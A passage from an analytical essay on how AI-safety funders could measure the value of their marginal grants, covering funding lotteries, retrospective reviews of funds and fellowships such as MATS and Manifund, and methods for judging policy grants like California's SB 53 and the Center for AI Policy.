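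Funders that use golden tickets should limit them strictly. In one Swiss call, 22 percent of unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line, so a funder that let any single reviewer approve a grant would have had to fund all of those as well. To find out whether the tickets work, a funder could also fund an equal number of runners-up by average score and later compare the two groups.

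### The lottery as an experiment

A lottery is much more valuable as a way to measure what grants do than as a way to choose them. Winners and losers are alike on average, even in qualities that no one recorded, so an analyst can compare their outcomes directly, without the fitted lines that a regression discontinuity needs. If the lottery is used to break ties at the funding cutoff, they are also the marginal applicants.

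The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants in one of its schemes since 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 of these applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95 percent credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43).

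These intervals are too wide to show whether the grants worked, because they include both a one-third cut in a researcher's output and an increase of more than a third. The 7 percent increase that Jacob and Lefgren found for NIH grants is well inside that range. A trial like New Zealand's would need about 5,000 researchers to detect an effect that small reliably. The New Zealand trial's method was sound, but one scheme at one funder supplied far too few researchers, and many useful results may take more than four years to appear.

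### How many applicants a trial needs

An alignment funder could choose an outcome that needs fewer people, such as whether applicants still work on AI safety two years later. Suppose half of the losers do, and the funder wants to detect a grant that raises this to 65 percent. For an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 percent level, the number in each group is

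n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p is the share of losers still in the field and q the share of winners. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.65, this gives about 170 winners and 170 losers. If the grant raised the share only to 60 percent, the funder would need about 390 in each group.

A call that draws 500 applications might have 60 close to the funding cutoff. With 30 winners and 30 losers, the funder could estimate the difference between the groups' outcomes only to within about 25 percentage points, so it would need about six such calls to reach 340 people. With three losers for every winner, it could get the same precision from fewer grants, about 110, along with 325 rejections.

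A trial of whether a lottery chooses better than a panel would be much harder. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) works through such a trial for a British health research programme. One set of applications would go to a lottery and another to the usual committee, and the trial would compare how much patients gained from the studies each one funded. To detect a moderate difference, it would need 132 funded studies in each arm. At a success rate of 20 percent, that means 1,320 applications, which a large funder with several panels would need more than seven years to collect. Results for patients would arrive around year 17.

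A funder that wants to know its marginal value, meaning what a grant at the funding line changes, can skip that trial and compare winners and losers within one draw. To answer questions such as who would have won under a lottery, Stafford and colleagues suggest a "shadow experiment", in which the funder makes its decisions as usual and simulates the draw on a computer.

### A draw near the alignment bar

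A lottery would suit grants that let people enter the field, such as stipends for new researchers or money to retrain, because many people apply for similar sums and can sensibly be judged by the same outcome. If 170 winners received $100,000 each, the grants would cost $17 million, which the funder would have spent on similar applicants anyway. The lottery would make selection slightly worse, a loss the tie-break example put at 1 to 2 percent of the portfolio's value, and the funder would also have to follow up with people.

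Lotteries are less suited to grants of $20 million. Giving one to each of 170 winners would cost $3.4 billion, almost twice what the whole field expected to receive from its main funders in 2026. Very few organisations apply for such sums, and they have little in common. If a funder tossed a coin between a new institute and an expansion of an existing lab, it would learn what happened to two organisations, but it couldn't estimate the average effect of such grants. It would also be ignoring what its staff had learned in weeks of investigation.

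Even for small grants, a lottery gives clean evidence only about the outcome the funder measures. Extraordinary successes would be too rare to compare between funded and unfunded applicants. If the grants keep people in the field, the funder still has to judge how valuable it is to keep them there.

The funder should choose its main outcome measure before the draw, so that it can't later pick whichever one looks best. It should also balance the groups in advance, for example by drawing separately among students and experienced researchers. The organisers at Leeds had planned to draw again if the winners came disproportionately from a privileged group, but redrawing after seeing the winners complicates the analysis and invites suspicion. The Swiss funder picks pieces of paper from a glass jar in public, which makes tampering difficult.

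Several small funders could combine their draws if they agreed on which outcome to measure and when. A funder that repeats its draw as its budget grows could compare its newest marginal grants with its older ones.

### Objections

Grantmakers still use their judgement in a tie-break lottery, although many would say that a lottery discards it. They decide who wins outright, who loses outright and who is too close to call. If an investigator has a strong reason to fund someone near the line, the funder can make that grant directly, as long as it does so before the draw and leaves the case out of the comparison. Staff could also record which applicants in the draw they would have chosen. If their choices do no better than the others among both winners and losers, the funder has learned that it can spend less time on close decisions.

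In a lottery, a funder with a fixed bar, rather than a fixed budget, turns away some people it would otherwise have funded, but it also funds an equal number just below the bar. If scores near the bar are as noisy as studies of reviewers suggest, funding either group is worth nearly the same.

Lottery losers may also find money elsewhere. Suppose that a grant raises the chance of staying in the field from 50 to 65 percent, but a third of the losers receive an equivalent grant from another funder. Then 55 percent of the losers stay, and the measured difference is only 10 points. Those 10 points are the effect of this funder's grants on its applicants, and the money it saved the other funders is a separate benefit. To estimate the effect of funding itself, the analyst can divide the 10 points by the two-thirds of losers who went without, which gives the original 15. The funder would need about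 370 people in each group instead of 170 to detect the smaller difference, and it would have to ask everyone about other grants.

Many losers may give up on their ideas. Among unfunded applicants to the Austrian programme who answered a survey, 37 percent said they would not pursue the idea further and 33 percent said they had reapplied or would do so. In alignment, a winner may also start an organisation and hire a loser, who then stays in the field because of someone else's grant. This makes the grants look less effective than they were, a problem that a large science funder can mostly ignore. An alignment funder can detect it only by asking where people work and who pays them.

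The most serious objection to a lottery is that it could fund a harmful project. Some safety research may also help companies build more dangerous systems, and a clumsy campaign can turn officials against a good policy. Two projects can have the same average score even though one is harmless and the other has a small chance of doing great damage. A funder should check for harm separately, before the draw, and should not let high marks for quality offset a serious risk. It should enter only projects it would be content to fund. If it can't tell whether a project would help or hurt, it should investigate further or reject it.

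## Looking back at alignment grants

No alignment funder is known to have held such a draw and followed both groups. The field does have a few ex-post evaluations, in which someone judges grants by what happened afterward. These are inexpensive, and they cover alignment rather than biomedicine. But most describe what grantees went on to do without estimating how much of it would have happened without the grant.

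### Twenty-three grants, two years on

The earliest public review of this kind seems to be *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021). It covers two rounds of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly backed individuals and new projects. Nuño Sempere left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and assessed the other 23 by himself, mostly from a short web search for each. He judged that six had done better than expected, five about as well as expected, and three less well than hoped, and that three had failed. He found very little information about the other six, which had received 36 percent of the money.

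Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent, but by his own count 11 of the 23 grants (48 percent) met or beat expectations. The figure would be 74 percent if the six obscure grants had all gone well. Some of them may have gone well, since when he followed up on grantees with little online presence, he found that some had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

He judged each project by whether it did as well as expected, so a modest project could pass with results that would count as failure for an ambitious one. He rated a $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's videos about AI alignment "more successful than expected" because the average audience had grown from about 20,000 views to 107,000. He noted that the videos' value probably depended on whether viewers became researchers or donors, which he could not measure.

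Sempere did not separate the grants that barely passed from those the fund had been sure of, and he did not look at rejected applicants. He noticed that people who had already done similar work succeeded more often. That may help a funder choose applicants who are likely to succeed, but those people may also have been the most likely to continue without a grant.

By the time the fund announced its closure in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which housed it. Sempere's review covers less than 3 percent of those grants. One of the managers later wrote that the fund had commissioned more retrospective work but was unhappy with the results.

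### Judging the funder instead of the grants

Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that advises donors, evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy in 2023, mostly by judging how they made decisions. The work took about ten researcher-days per organisation, including planning and discussion, according to its *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*.

*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) describes its own limits. Longview showed the evaluators, from Giving What We Can, only some of its reasoning and only one proposal that it had considered thoroughly but not funded. The evaluators found the arguments logical but relied on Longview and its advisers for most of the technical premises. They could check one older grant against Longview's forecasts, and the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. Giving What We Can also disclosed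 a conflict of interest, because it had started the fund and written the fund's public reports.

The evaluators wanted to know whether a donor's extra dollar would do more good at Longview's fund or at the Long-Term Future Fund. They found no answer they could justify, so they recommended both and split their own fund's money equally between them. Reading a funder's documents for ten days can reveal careless grantmaking, but it probably can't show what the funder's last grant achieved.

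An evaluation of a funder's judgement also goes out of date when the funder's staff leave. In *Closing the LTFF*, the outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund explains that its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, so a new team should not inherit the name. Giving What We Can agrees, and on its page about the successor, *Effective Altruism Funds*, it declines to carry over its 2023 conclusion and expects to do a new evaluation in early 2027.

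### Counting new researchers

Training programmes can at least count the researchers they produce. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research, whose directors are former participants, to estimate how many researchers the camp had produced. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024), Arb traced the careers of 101 people from three camps and surveyed all past participants, about 10 percent of whom replied.

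| Who counts as a new researcher | Share of participants | Cost per new researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Published on AI after the camp but not before | 20.8% | $14,000 |
| The same, without earlier research experience in AI or related fields | 7.9% | $38,000 |
| Called the camp pivotal, as a share of survey replies | 16.7% | $18,000 |
| The same, as a share of all 249 participants | 1.6% | $187,000 |

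The costs assume $300,000, the top of the organisers' proposed budget, for 100 participants. The highest cost is 13 times the lowest because the estimates use different assumptions about people who did not reply and about what participants would have done without the camp. Holton and Yagudin settled on a rate of 5 to 10 percent and a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher, but could not assess how good the researchers were.

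Even the eight people counted in the 7.9 percent might have found another way into the field, since the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety. Tracking rejected applicants would have shown how often that happens. The rate also comes from small camps, with about 34 traced participants each, while the ninth camp had 130 people. If the organisers take the strongest applicants first, the last people admitted to a large camp should be less likely to become researchers than the average participant in a small one.

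MATS, a larger fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, has surveyed its alumni several times. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), 78 percent of the 72 respondents described their current work as alignment research, but only 46 percent of the alumni had replied. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90 percent, if all of them did.

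MATS has also published less flattering results. Among fellows who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety within five months and 17 percent had not found a job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and did.

### The MATS and Timaeus stories

Funders usually defend their record with the story of a small grant that led to something big. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving tells one about MATS. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The program had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety or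 security.

In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to the future founders of Timaeus so they could test a new approach to understanding how AI models develop during training. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund calculates that its "stake" would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all its regrants. It argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program".

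Both cases show that a small early grant can go to an organisation that later grows large, in Timaeus's case only three years before a nine-figure grant. A funder that refused every small, speculative proposal would have missed them. But Manifund picked its success stories after seeing how its grants turned out, partly by asking the AI model Claude to rank them. It lists six successes out of the 201 funded projects on its dashboard, and those six received about 15 percent of the money. Many of the other 195 may also be good projects, but readers can't tell from the list.

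Critics can select cases too. One critic went through the Long-Term Future Fund's database and highlighted a $100,000 grant for a video game about a problem in AI safety. We can learn as little about the fund's typical grant from that example as we can about Manifund's from Timaeus.

Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* is a fairer kind of self-review, though few of the grants were for alignment. The blog had given away about $3 million and asked all its grantees for updates. The review reports disappointments as well as successes and lists the grantees who did not reply. It also tries treating the grants as investments, with a hypothetical 5 percent stake in start-ups worth about $50 million. It calls the result a sanity check rather than a real number, partly because much of the value came from one company.

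### A later grant is not a result

Manifund's calculation counts money raised as good done, but the $160 million from Coefficient is for research that Resolution has not yet done. Resolution writes in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs, and that it hopes to raise more after it has demonstrated success.

Coefficient could also have spent the $160 million on something else, so Manifund should count only the good Resolution does with the money beyond what the next-best option would have done. If the two would do equal good per dollar, Resolution's existence adds nothing through that grant, however large it is. According to the job site Simplify, Resolution also brought in alignment researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, so Coefficient was not paying for Timaeus alone.

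Later funders' approval is not independent evidence that the first grant was good. Timaeus's co-founder Jesse Hoogland told Manifund that Manifund's public support had helped other funders see who was backing the work, and that he was "pretty sure" this had helped secure later money. As in the Dutch study of early-career grants, one award may lead to another whether or not the research improves.

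Selectors can also choose people for the wrong reasons. An unsigned MATS analysis of its applicants (2026) found that scores on a coding test predicted who got into the programme in three cohorts but were barely related to mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Restriction of range may explain part of this, because mentors rated only people who had got in. Still, anyone who used admission to MATS as a measure of research ability would partly have been measuring skill at coding tests.

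In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund's own 2025 review, Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have won its later funding even without Manifund, including $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He credits Manifund with bringing Timaeus into existence several months sooner and making it more financially secure.

Suppose a head start of several months was worth 1 unit, and Timaeus as a whole is worth 20 units more than whatever its staff and funders would otherwise have done. If there was a 30 percent chance that Timaeus would never have formed without Manifund, the grant was worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 units. If the chance was 5 percent, it was worth just under 2. We can't infer the chance from Timaeus's success, because Timaeus would look the same today in both cases. A better guide would be how often similar teams went ahead after funders turned them down.

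### Several funders, one success

The two best-known success stories in alignment grantmaking overlap. Hoogland had been a fellow at MATS, where he worked with Evan Hubinger, one of Manifund's regrantors. Coefficient could therefore count Timaeus among the achievements of its $250,000 grant to MATS, and MATS, Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund could each claim it too.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is another example. Manifund lists Apollo as a success, but Manifund's $335,000 came after $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Safety Camp's organisers also list two of Apollo's founders as alumni. Training programmes often share alumni. Among more than 600 alumni of nine major AI safety fellowships, about a fifth had done at least one other.

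Suppose a project needs two grants from different funders and produces 10 units of good only if it gets both. Each funder can truthfully say that its grant made a difference of 10 units, because the project would have produced nothing without it, so together they claim 20. If either grant alone would have been enough, neither made a difference given the other, although together they produced all 10 units.

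The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each funder's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the funders could have arrived. In both examples each funder gets 5 units. Sempere had this in mind when he noted that Miles also earned money from supporters, which reduced the fund's share of the credit for his videos.

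Shapley values are useful for adding up what a whole field has achieved. A funder deciding on its next grant instead needs to estimate the grant's counterfactual impact, given its best guess of what others will do.

### Late results and old margins

Reviewing grants too early can make good ones look like failures. Two years after Coefficient's 2019 grant, the interval Sempere used for his sample, MATS had not yet finished its first cohort. Publications also take time. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* shows that 76 percent of fellows from the sixth programme had published something after about two years, compared with 14 percent of fellows from the ninth after about six months.

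If a funder waits for clearer results, those results will describe a margin that no longer exists. When the Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, few others made AI safety grants, so a rejected applicant had few alternatives. By 2026, several funders ran large programmes for the same kinds of people, so a similar grant was less likely to be decisive. The funding bar also changes. When the critic complained about the video game, a fund manager replied that the bar had been much lower when that grant was made because more money was available.

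Manifund faces the same problem as it tries to expand. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. That is plausible, since a regrantor may know of a few excellent projects that nobody else has noticed. But all six of its success stories began between July 2023 and January 2024, when its programme was new, so they are much stronger evidence for giving regrantors a first $100,000 than a second.

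A stable average rating also can't show that marginal grants are still as good as before. Mentors gave MATS fellows an average rating of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts. If a programme grew from 100 fellows to 120 and the extra 20 were each rated one point lower, the average would fall by only 0.17 points, which would be easy to miss when cohort averages already vary by 0.3.

### Sampling the margin

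A funder could learn much more from a random sample that includes extra borderline cases. Suppose a fund makes 200 grants a year and keeps the scores it used to decide on applications. Two years later, an evaluator divides the applications into three groups and picks some at random from each.

| Group | Applications | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Grants that barely passed | 60 | 40 |
| All other grants | 140 | 20 |
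| Applications that narrowly failed | 60 | 40 |

Because borderline grants are overrepresented in the sample, the evaluator has to weight the results to describe the whole portfolio. Each sampled borderline grant stands for 1.5 grants, and each of the others stands for seven. If 16 of the 40 borderline grants and 14 of the 20 others succeed, the estimated success rate is (16 × 1.5 + 14 × 7)/200, or 61 percent, for the whole fund and 40 percent for borderline grants.

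A sample of 20 from 140 grants would probably miss the year's one great success, so the evaluator should also do a quick search on all 260 applications. If a rejected project turns out to be the great success, the funder will want to know that too.

For each of the 100 sampled cases, a researcher writes a two-page summary of what the person or project did, using the same questions for winners and near misses. The summary leaves out the original scores and the funding decision. Three judges from outside the fund then rate the work separately, comparing it with a few well-known projects so that "success" means the same thing each time. If forecasts were recorded when the grant was made, the judges can also compare the work with those. Judges will recognise some projects and should flag them so the evaluator can check whether those ratings differ from the rest.

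Evaluating a past grant takes more than one judge, even when the facts are clear. Manifund's regrantors helped pay for a 2024 overview of AI safety research, which got about half as many upvotes as the previous year's edition. Richardson would still have endorsed the grant had he known the outcome, but Neel Nanda, one of the regrantors who made it, was less sure that it had been particularly good.

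The researcher also has to estimate what would have happened without the money. Winners can say whether they had other offers, and other funders can say whether they would have paid. Both may be wrong, but the researcher can also check what applicants who narrowly missed a grant did after being rejected. If most winners say they would have given up without the grant, but half of those applicants went ahead anyway, the funder should trust the winners' accounts less.

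Suppose 40 percent of borderline grants succeed, as do 25 percent of near misses. If the two groups were otherwise alike, 100 borderline grants would cause 15 successes, because 25 would have happened anyway. At $100,000 per grant, each extra success would cost about $670,000, compared with $250,000 if all 40 successes were credited to the grants. With 40 cases in each group per year, the first year's estimate of the difference would be accurate only to within about 20 percentage points, which would rule out little. After five years, it would be accurate to within about 9 points. Unless the funder chose among borderline applications by lottery, the near misses may also have been slightly weaker from the start, which would make the grants look more effective than they were.

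The work would take roughly 1,600 hours:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Quick search on 260 applications, 15 minutes each | 65 |
| Summaries of 100 cases, 8 hours each | 800 |
| Questions about other funding and alternatives, 2 hours per case | 200 |
| Three judges, 1 hour each per case | 300 |
| Planning, sampling and analysis | 235 |

At $100 an hour, this comes to $160,000. Paying the 40 near misses $200 each for their answers would add $8,000. The total effort is about 20 times what Giving What We Can spent on each fund. If the grants averaged about $43,000, as the Long-Term Future Fund's did, the review would cost 2 percent of the year's grants. At an average of $100,000, it would cost 0.8 percent. Even at 2 percent, the review would be worth its cost if the findings led the fund to move a tenth of its budget to work that was more than 20 percent better.

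The design works best for small grants to people and new projects. Reviewing policy organisations requires different methods because so much of their work is private, and a fund's few largest grants should each get a separate review. Outsiders can examine a funder's marginal grants if the funder lets them. In 2023 Giving What We Can looked at an animal welfare fund's recent marginal grants and judged them good enough to recommend giving the fund more money.

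MATS could start with data it already has. For its summer 2026 programme, about 2,200 people applied, around 120 received offers and another 63 went on a waiting list. If MATS followed everyone for two years, it could estimate the difference in outcomes between those with offers and those left on the waiting list to within about 15 percentage points. The people with offers were probably already stronger, so the gap would overstate the programme's effect. A small gap would therefore give MATS good reason to doubt that its last few places were changing anyone's career.

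## Judging grants for policy and advocacy

When a group campaigns for a law, nobody can observe how the vote would have gone without the campaign, so evaluators of policy grants mostly investigate how the decision came about. MATS, by contrast, can compare the people it admitted with those it left on its waiting list.

### Why a law is poor evidence

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy researcher Mark Schmitt illustrated the difficulty of judging advocacy by comparing two long American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars, worked out the technical details years ahead and held talks with likely opponents. Congress passed their law in 2010. Supporters of a limit on carbon emissions had huge publicity, a united group of environmental organisations and the backing of large businesses,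 but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference in outcome may have been mostly luck.

Even well-run campaigns usually fail, so a funder can make ten good policy grants and see no law passed. When a law does pass, many groups can claim credit. For example, academic research on costs and political organising unrelated to health both contributed to the Affordable Care Act.

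Opponents also adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls worked until everyone did it, and lawsuits by public-interest groups became somewhat less effective once the targets learned to fight back. The next grant for a tactic may therefore achieve less than its past victories suggest.

Some of the best evidence is confidential. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress, reported that three offices had accepted its edits to AI bills, but it would not name them because that would have broken Washington's norms. Groups can instead publish how many meetings they held, but *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012) warns that such counts may reveal little about whether a policymaker's views or actions changed.

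### Tracing a decision

In process tracing, an evaluator lists rival explanations for a decision and tests them against dated evidence. Suppose a grantee says it got a clause into a bill. If the clause was already in a draft written before the grantee started work, the claim is false. If unusual wording from the grantee's memo first shows up in the bill's next draft, the claim is probably true.

Some evidence is much more informative than the rest. Suppose the evaluator initially gives the claim a 30 percent chance of being true. If a matching memo would turn up 40 percent of the time when such a claim is true and 2 percent of the time when it is false, finding one raises the chance to 90 percent. Public thanks from the legislator might be 80 percent likely if the claim is true and 50 percent likely if it is false, so they would raise the chance only from 30 to 41 percent. Finding no memo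 lowers it only to 21 percent, because people often agree on such things in conversation without writing them down.

Contribution analysis starts with the grantee's account of how its work was supposed to lead to the law. For example, the account might be that a legislator's staff read the grantee's report, the legislator adopted its proposal, and a committee kept the proposal in the bill. The evaluator gathers evidence for each step, looks for other causes, and collects more evidence where the account is weakest. The evaluator then judges whether the grant contributed. A grant can contribute to a law that would have passed anyway, so a funder also needs to know whether the grant changed the outcome.

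Both methods rely on interviews, preferably with officials who have no stake in the grant. The interviewer can ask who shaped a bill without mentioning the grantee, and see whether the official names it. Teles and Schmitt warn that people judge their rivals too harshly and their friends too kindly, and that insiders may not confide in a hired consultant. A grantmaker who has known the officials for years may hear more, but also has a reputation to protect.

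INCLUDE, a research platform on development policy, recommends combining several methods. *Evaluation of public policy advocacy* (2014) reports a systematic evaluation of a business advocacy programme in Tanzania and argues that evaluators can assess both the process and the results of advocacy.

Teles and Schmitt are more doubtful and consider it almost impossible to evaluate a single advocacy project. They would rather judge whole organisations by their reputation, influence and adaptability, and a funder's portfolio over as long a period as possible. In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, because the advocate has to have a bullet ready but when it fires depends mostly on chance.

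Practising evaluators replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that their field has more to offer than randomised trials. They help clients write down how they expect change to happen and then check which assumptions were wrong. A funder that wants to know the value of its marginal grants should probably side with the evaluators, because a portfolio's record shows only how its grants did on average. It can write down its assumptions for the last few grants it approved and check them.

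### Who passed SB 53

California's SB 53 shows how much such an investigation can establish. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and its official sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose it or help develop it.

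Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. A funder that judged the two groups only by results would have considered them failures in 2024 and successes in 2025.

| Possible explanation | Evidence on the public record | What an evaluator could look for |
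|---|---|---|
| The sponsors' work got the bill through | Three groups officially sponsored it | Dated memos and drafts, and what Wiener's staff would have done with one sponsor fewer |
| An expert report made a bill acceptable to the governor | Newsom announced an expert group when he vetoed SB 1047. It issued its final report in June 2025, and Wiener added the safety-framework rules in July | Whether the governor's office said what it would sign |
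| Companies had less reason to fight a milder bill | SB 53 left out SB 1047's audit requirement, and Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025 | What lobbyists for companies that had opposed SB 1047 say about the change |

The dates suggest that the expert report helped to produce the safety-framework rules. It can't be the source of the whistleblower protections, because SB 1047 already contained them. A grant for the losing SB 1047 campaign may also have helped to produce the later law, because Newsom's expert group grew out of the fight over that bill.

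Sponsorship shows that the three groups took part, but not how much the outcome depended on any one of them. If one had run short of money, the other two might have done its work. An evaluator would have to ask Wiener's staff, the governor's office and the bill's opponents separately how much each group mattered, and might still end up with a wide range of estimates.

The value of SB 53 is uncertain too. Several leading companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law matters mainly if it makes them keep their promises or binds companies that made none. Congress could also override it. Teles and Schmitt advise funders to consider whether a reform will last, citing the 1986 US tax reform, which was undone over the following years.

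### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy had a more ambitious aim than SB 53. It wanted Congress to require independent audits of the most advanced AI models and to let a new government office block models with inadequate audits. Its executive director says that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. In May 2025 he appealed to the public for money, when the center had about $150,000 left and its ten-person team cost at least $1.6 million a year.

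By then the center had held 406 meetings with congressional staff and appeared in 46 news stories. None of the three bills that included its edits had passed. The center soon ran out of money and closed, and its director published the funders' replies.

Open Philanthropy praised the center's policy ideas but doubted its political skills. It wrote that the center's counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar" for lobbying organisations, and that the field now had more good groups than donors could support. Longview Philanthropy said it had more promising policy opportunities than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection in 2024, saying it had too many applications to give feedback. One of its managers later told the center's director about a concern that the center was blurring the line between ordinary AI failures and the risk of extinction,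 and might give up clarity to gain influence.

The director concluded that funders of AI policy have no feedback to learn from. He argued that a malaria funder can track infection rates, but an AI policy funder will find out whether there is a catastrophe only when it is too late to change its grants. He suspected that grantmakers, many of them former researchers, fell back on funding the kind of work they knew. He estimated that the field had three policy researchers for every advocate.

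This account is one-sided, and its author's organisation had just lost its funding. He did send drafts of his criticism to the main funders, and he says several corrected facts but none answered his central point. One grantmaker defended the field's reliance on judgement, telling him that accurate cost-effectiveness estimates are very difficult to make.

A former staff member was more critical of the center, writing in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025) that it hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lacked a clear direction. Two founding team members left early. People who knew the funders said these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and several other advocacy groups found money. The staff member's most direct answer on whether the center's work had an impact is that "we don't really know".

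Some readers of the appeal raised a different objection. They argued that a donor should be wary of a group that all the major funders have turned down, because funders often know things about an applicant that they won't say in public. If legal limits on lobbying were the only obstacle, the funders could have recommended the center to donors who don't face those limits. Another reader considered the possibility of hidden problems and gave $10,000 anyway.

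The warning about hidden problems is sensible, but eight refusals may not be eight independent judgements. The center's director had sought money from eight funders and individuals, and he reports that some had heard from third parties that it was a poor opportunity. If they all relied on the same few people, the eighth refusal added little information. The ratio of researchers to advocates is also inconclusive, because a shortage of advocates might make the next one unusually valuable, or it might reflect a shortage of people who would be good at the job.

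### What funders could learn

The director later qualified his claim about feedback, writing that funders can assess policy grants, but only with deliberate effort. He suggested counting meetings, edits to bills and endorsements that congressional offices cite. One grantmaker had objected that such targets would encourage groups to hold hundreds of pointless meetings. Edits are harder to inflate, because a legislator has to accept them.

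A policy grant does good only if it changes a law or decision and that change reduces the risk from AI. Funders can often learn within a year or two whether the grant changed a law or decision, by checking whether an office adopted the grantee's text and whether a committee kept it, but they may never learn whether the change reduced the risk. Much technical alignment research has the same problem, so this lack of feedback is not in itself a reason to prefer research.

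The center's closure also let funders check their decision. If its work was easy to replace, another group should have taken it up. The former staff member knew of no advocacy group that was still developing legislation as ambitious as the center's. This suggests that the grant would have increased the total amount of this work, though it does not show that the work was valuable.

### When a grant changes the odds

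Suppose an AI law has a 20 percent chance of passing, and would do as much good as $1 billion of the funder's other grants. A $2 million advocacy grant slightly raises the chance. Its expected value is

change in the chance of passing × value of the law

| Change in the chance | Expected value | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $1 million | $0.50 |
| 0.2 percentage points | $2 million | $1 |
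| 1 percentage point | $10 million | $5 |

If the grant raises the bill's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth half its cost, and if it raises it by 1 point, it is worth five times its cost. The funder can't tell from outcomes which figure is right, because it would need about 25,600 comparable bills with such a grant, and as many without one, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 21 percent.

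A funder can at least check whether its estimates are consistent. If 30 grants supported this law and each is estimated to have raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, the estimates add up to 30 points, which is more than its whole chance. That can happen if the grants depended on one another, but more likely some of the estimates are too high.

One donor told the center's director that it looked at how much good a group's laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He replied that the center's laws were less likely to pass but would do much more good. Neither mentioned how much the group had changed the odds, which matters most. A grant that raised a law's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 million if the law were worth $10 billion, but only $1 million if the law were worth $1 billion. But if the law had almost no chance with or without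 the grant, its value would hardly matter.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, as an example of how much good technology policy can do. Such cases support a high estimate of a law's value, but they don't show how much another advocacy grant would change its chance of passing.

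A grant can also improve a law without making it more likely to pass. If a grantee's edits made the $1 billion law 2 percent better, they would be worth $20 million if it passed. Their expected value would be $4 million if the bill had a 20 percent chance of passing, and $400,000 if it had a 2 percent chance.

Advocacy can also backfire. Suppose the grant has a 95 percent chance of adding 1 point and a 5 percent chance of turning the issue into a partisan fight and losing 10 points. On average it adds 0.45 points, so it is worth $4.5 million instead of $10 million. The damage could also spread to later AI bills, which this calculation ignores.

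### Why lobbying money faces a higher bar

American tax law is one reason funders set a higher bar for groups like the Center for AI Policy. Ordinary charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, can do only limited lobbying, but donors can deduct gifts to them. The center was a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby without that limit. Gifts to political 501(c)(4) groups are not tax deductible, as a reader pointed out in a correction to the AI news site Transformer.

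If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on every deductible dollar, a $1 million gift to a charity costs the donor $650,000. A 501(c)(4) would get only $650,000 for the same cost, so it would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be an equally good choice.

Many institutions face tighter limits. The center's former staff member reports, partly second-hand, that foundations, corporate matching schemes and donor-advised funds (accounts people use to give to charity over time) often can't support 501(c)(4) groups. *Stop donating to AI safety research* uses 501(c)(4) status as a rough guide to who else would fund a group. Manifund told the center that it had a limited budget for such groups. It committed $50,000, provided that the center raised that much on Manifund's platform, but wasn't sure it could handle the full $400,000 request.

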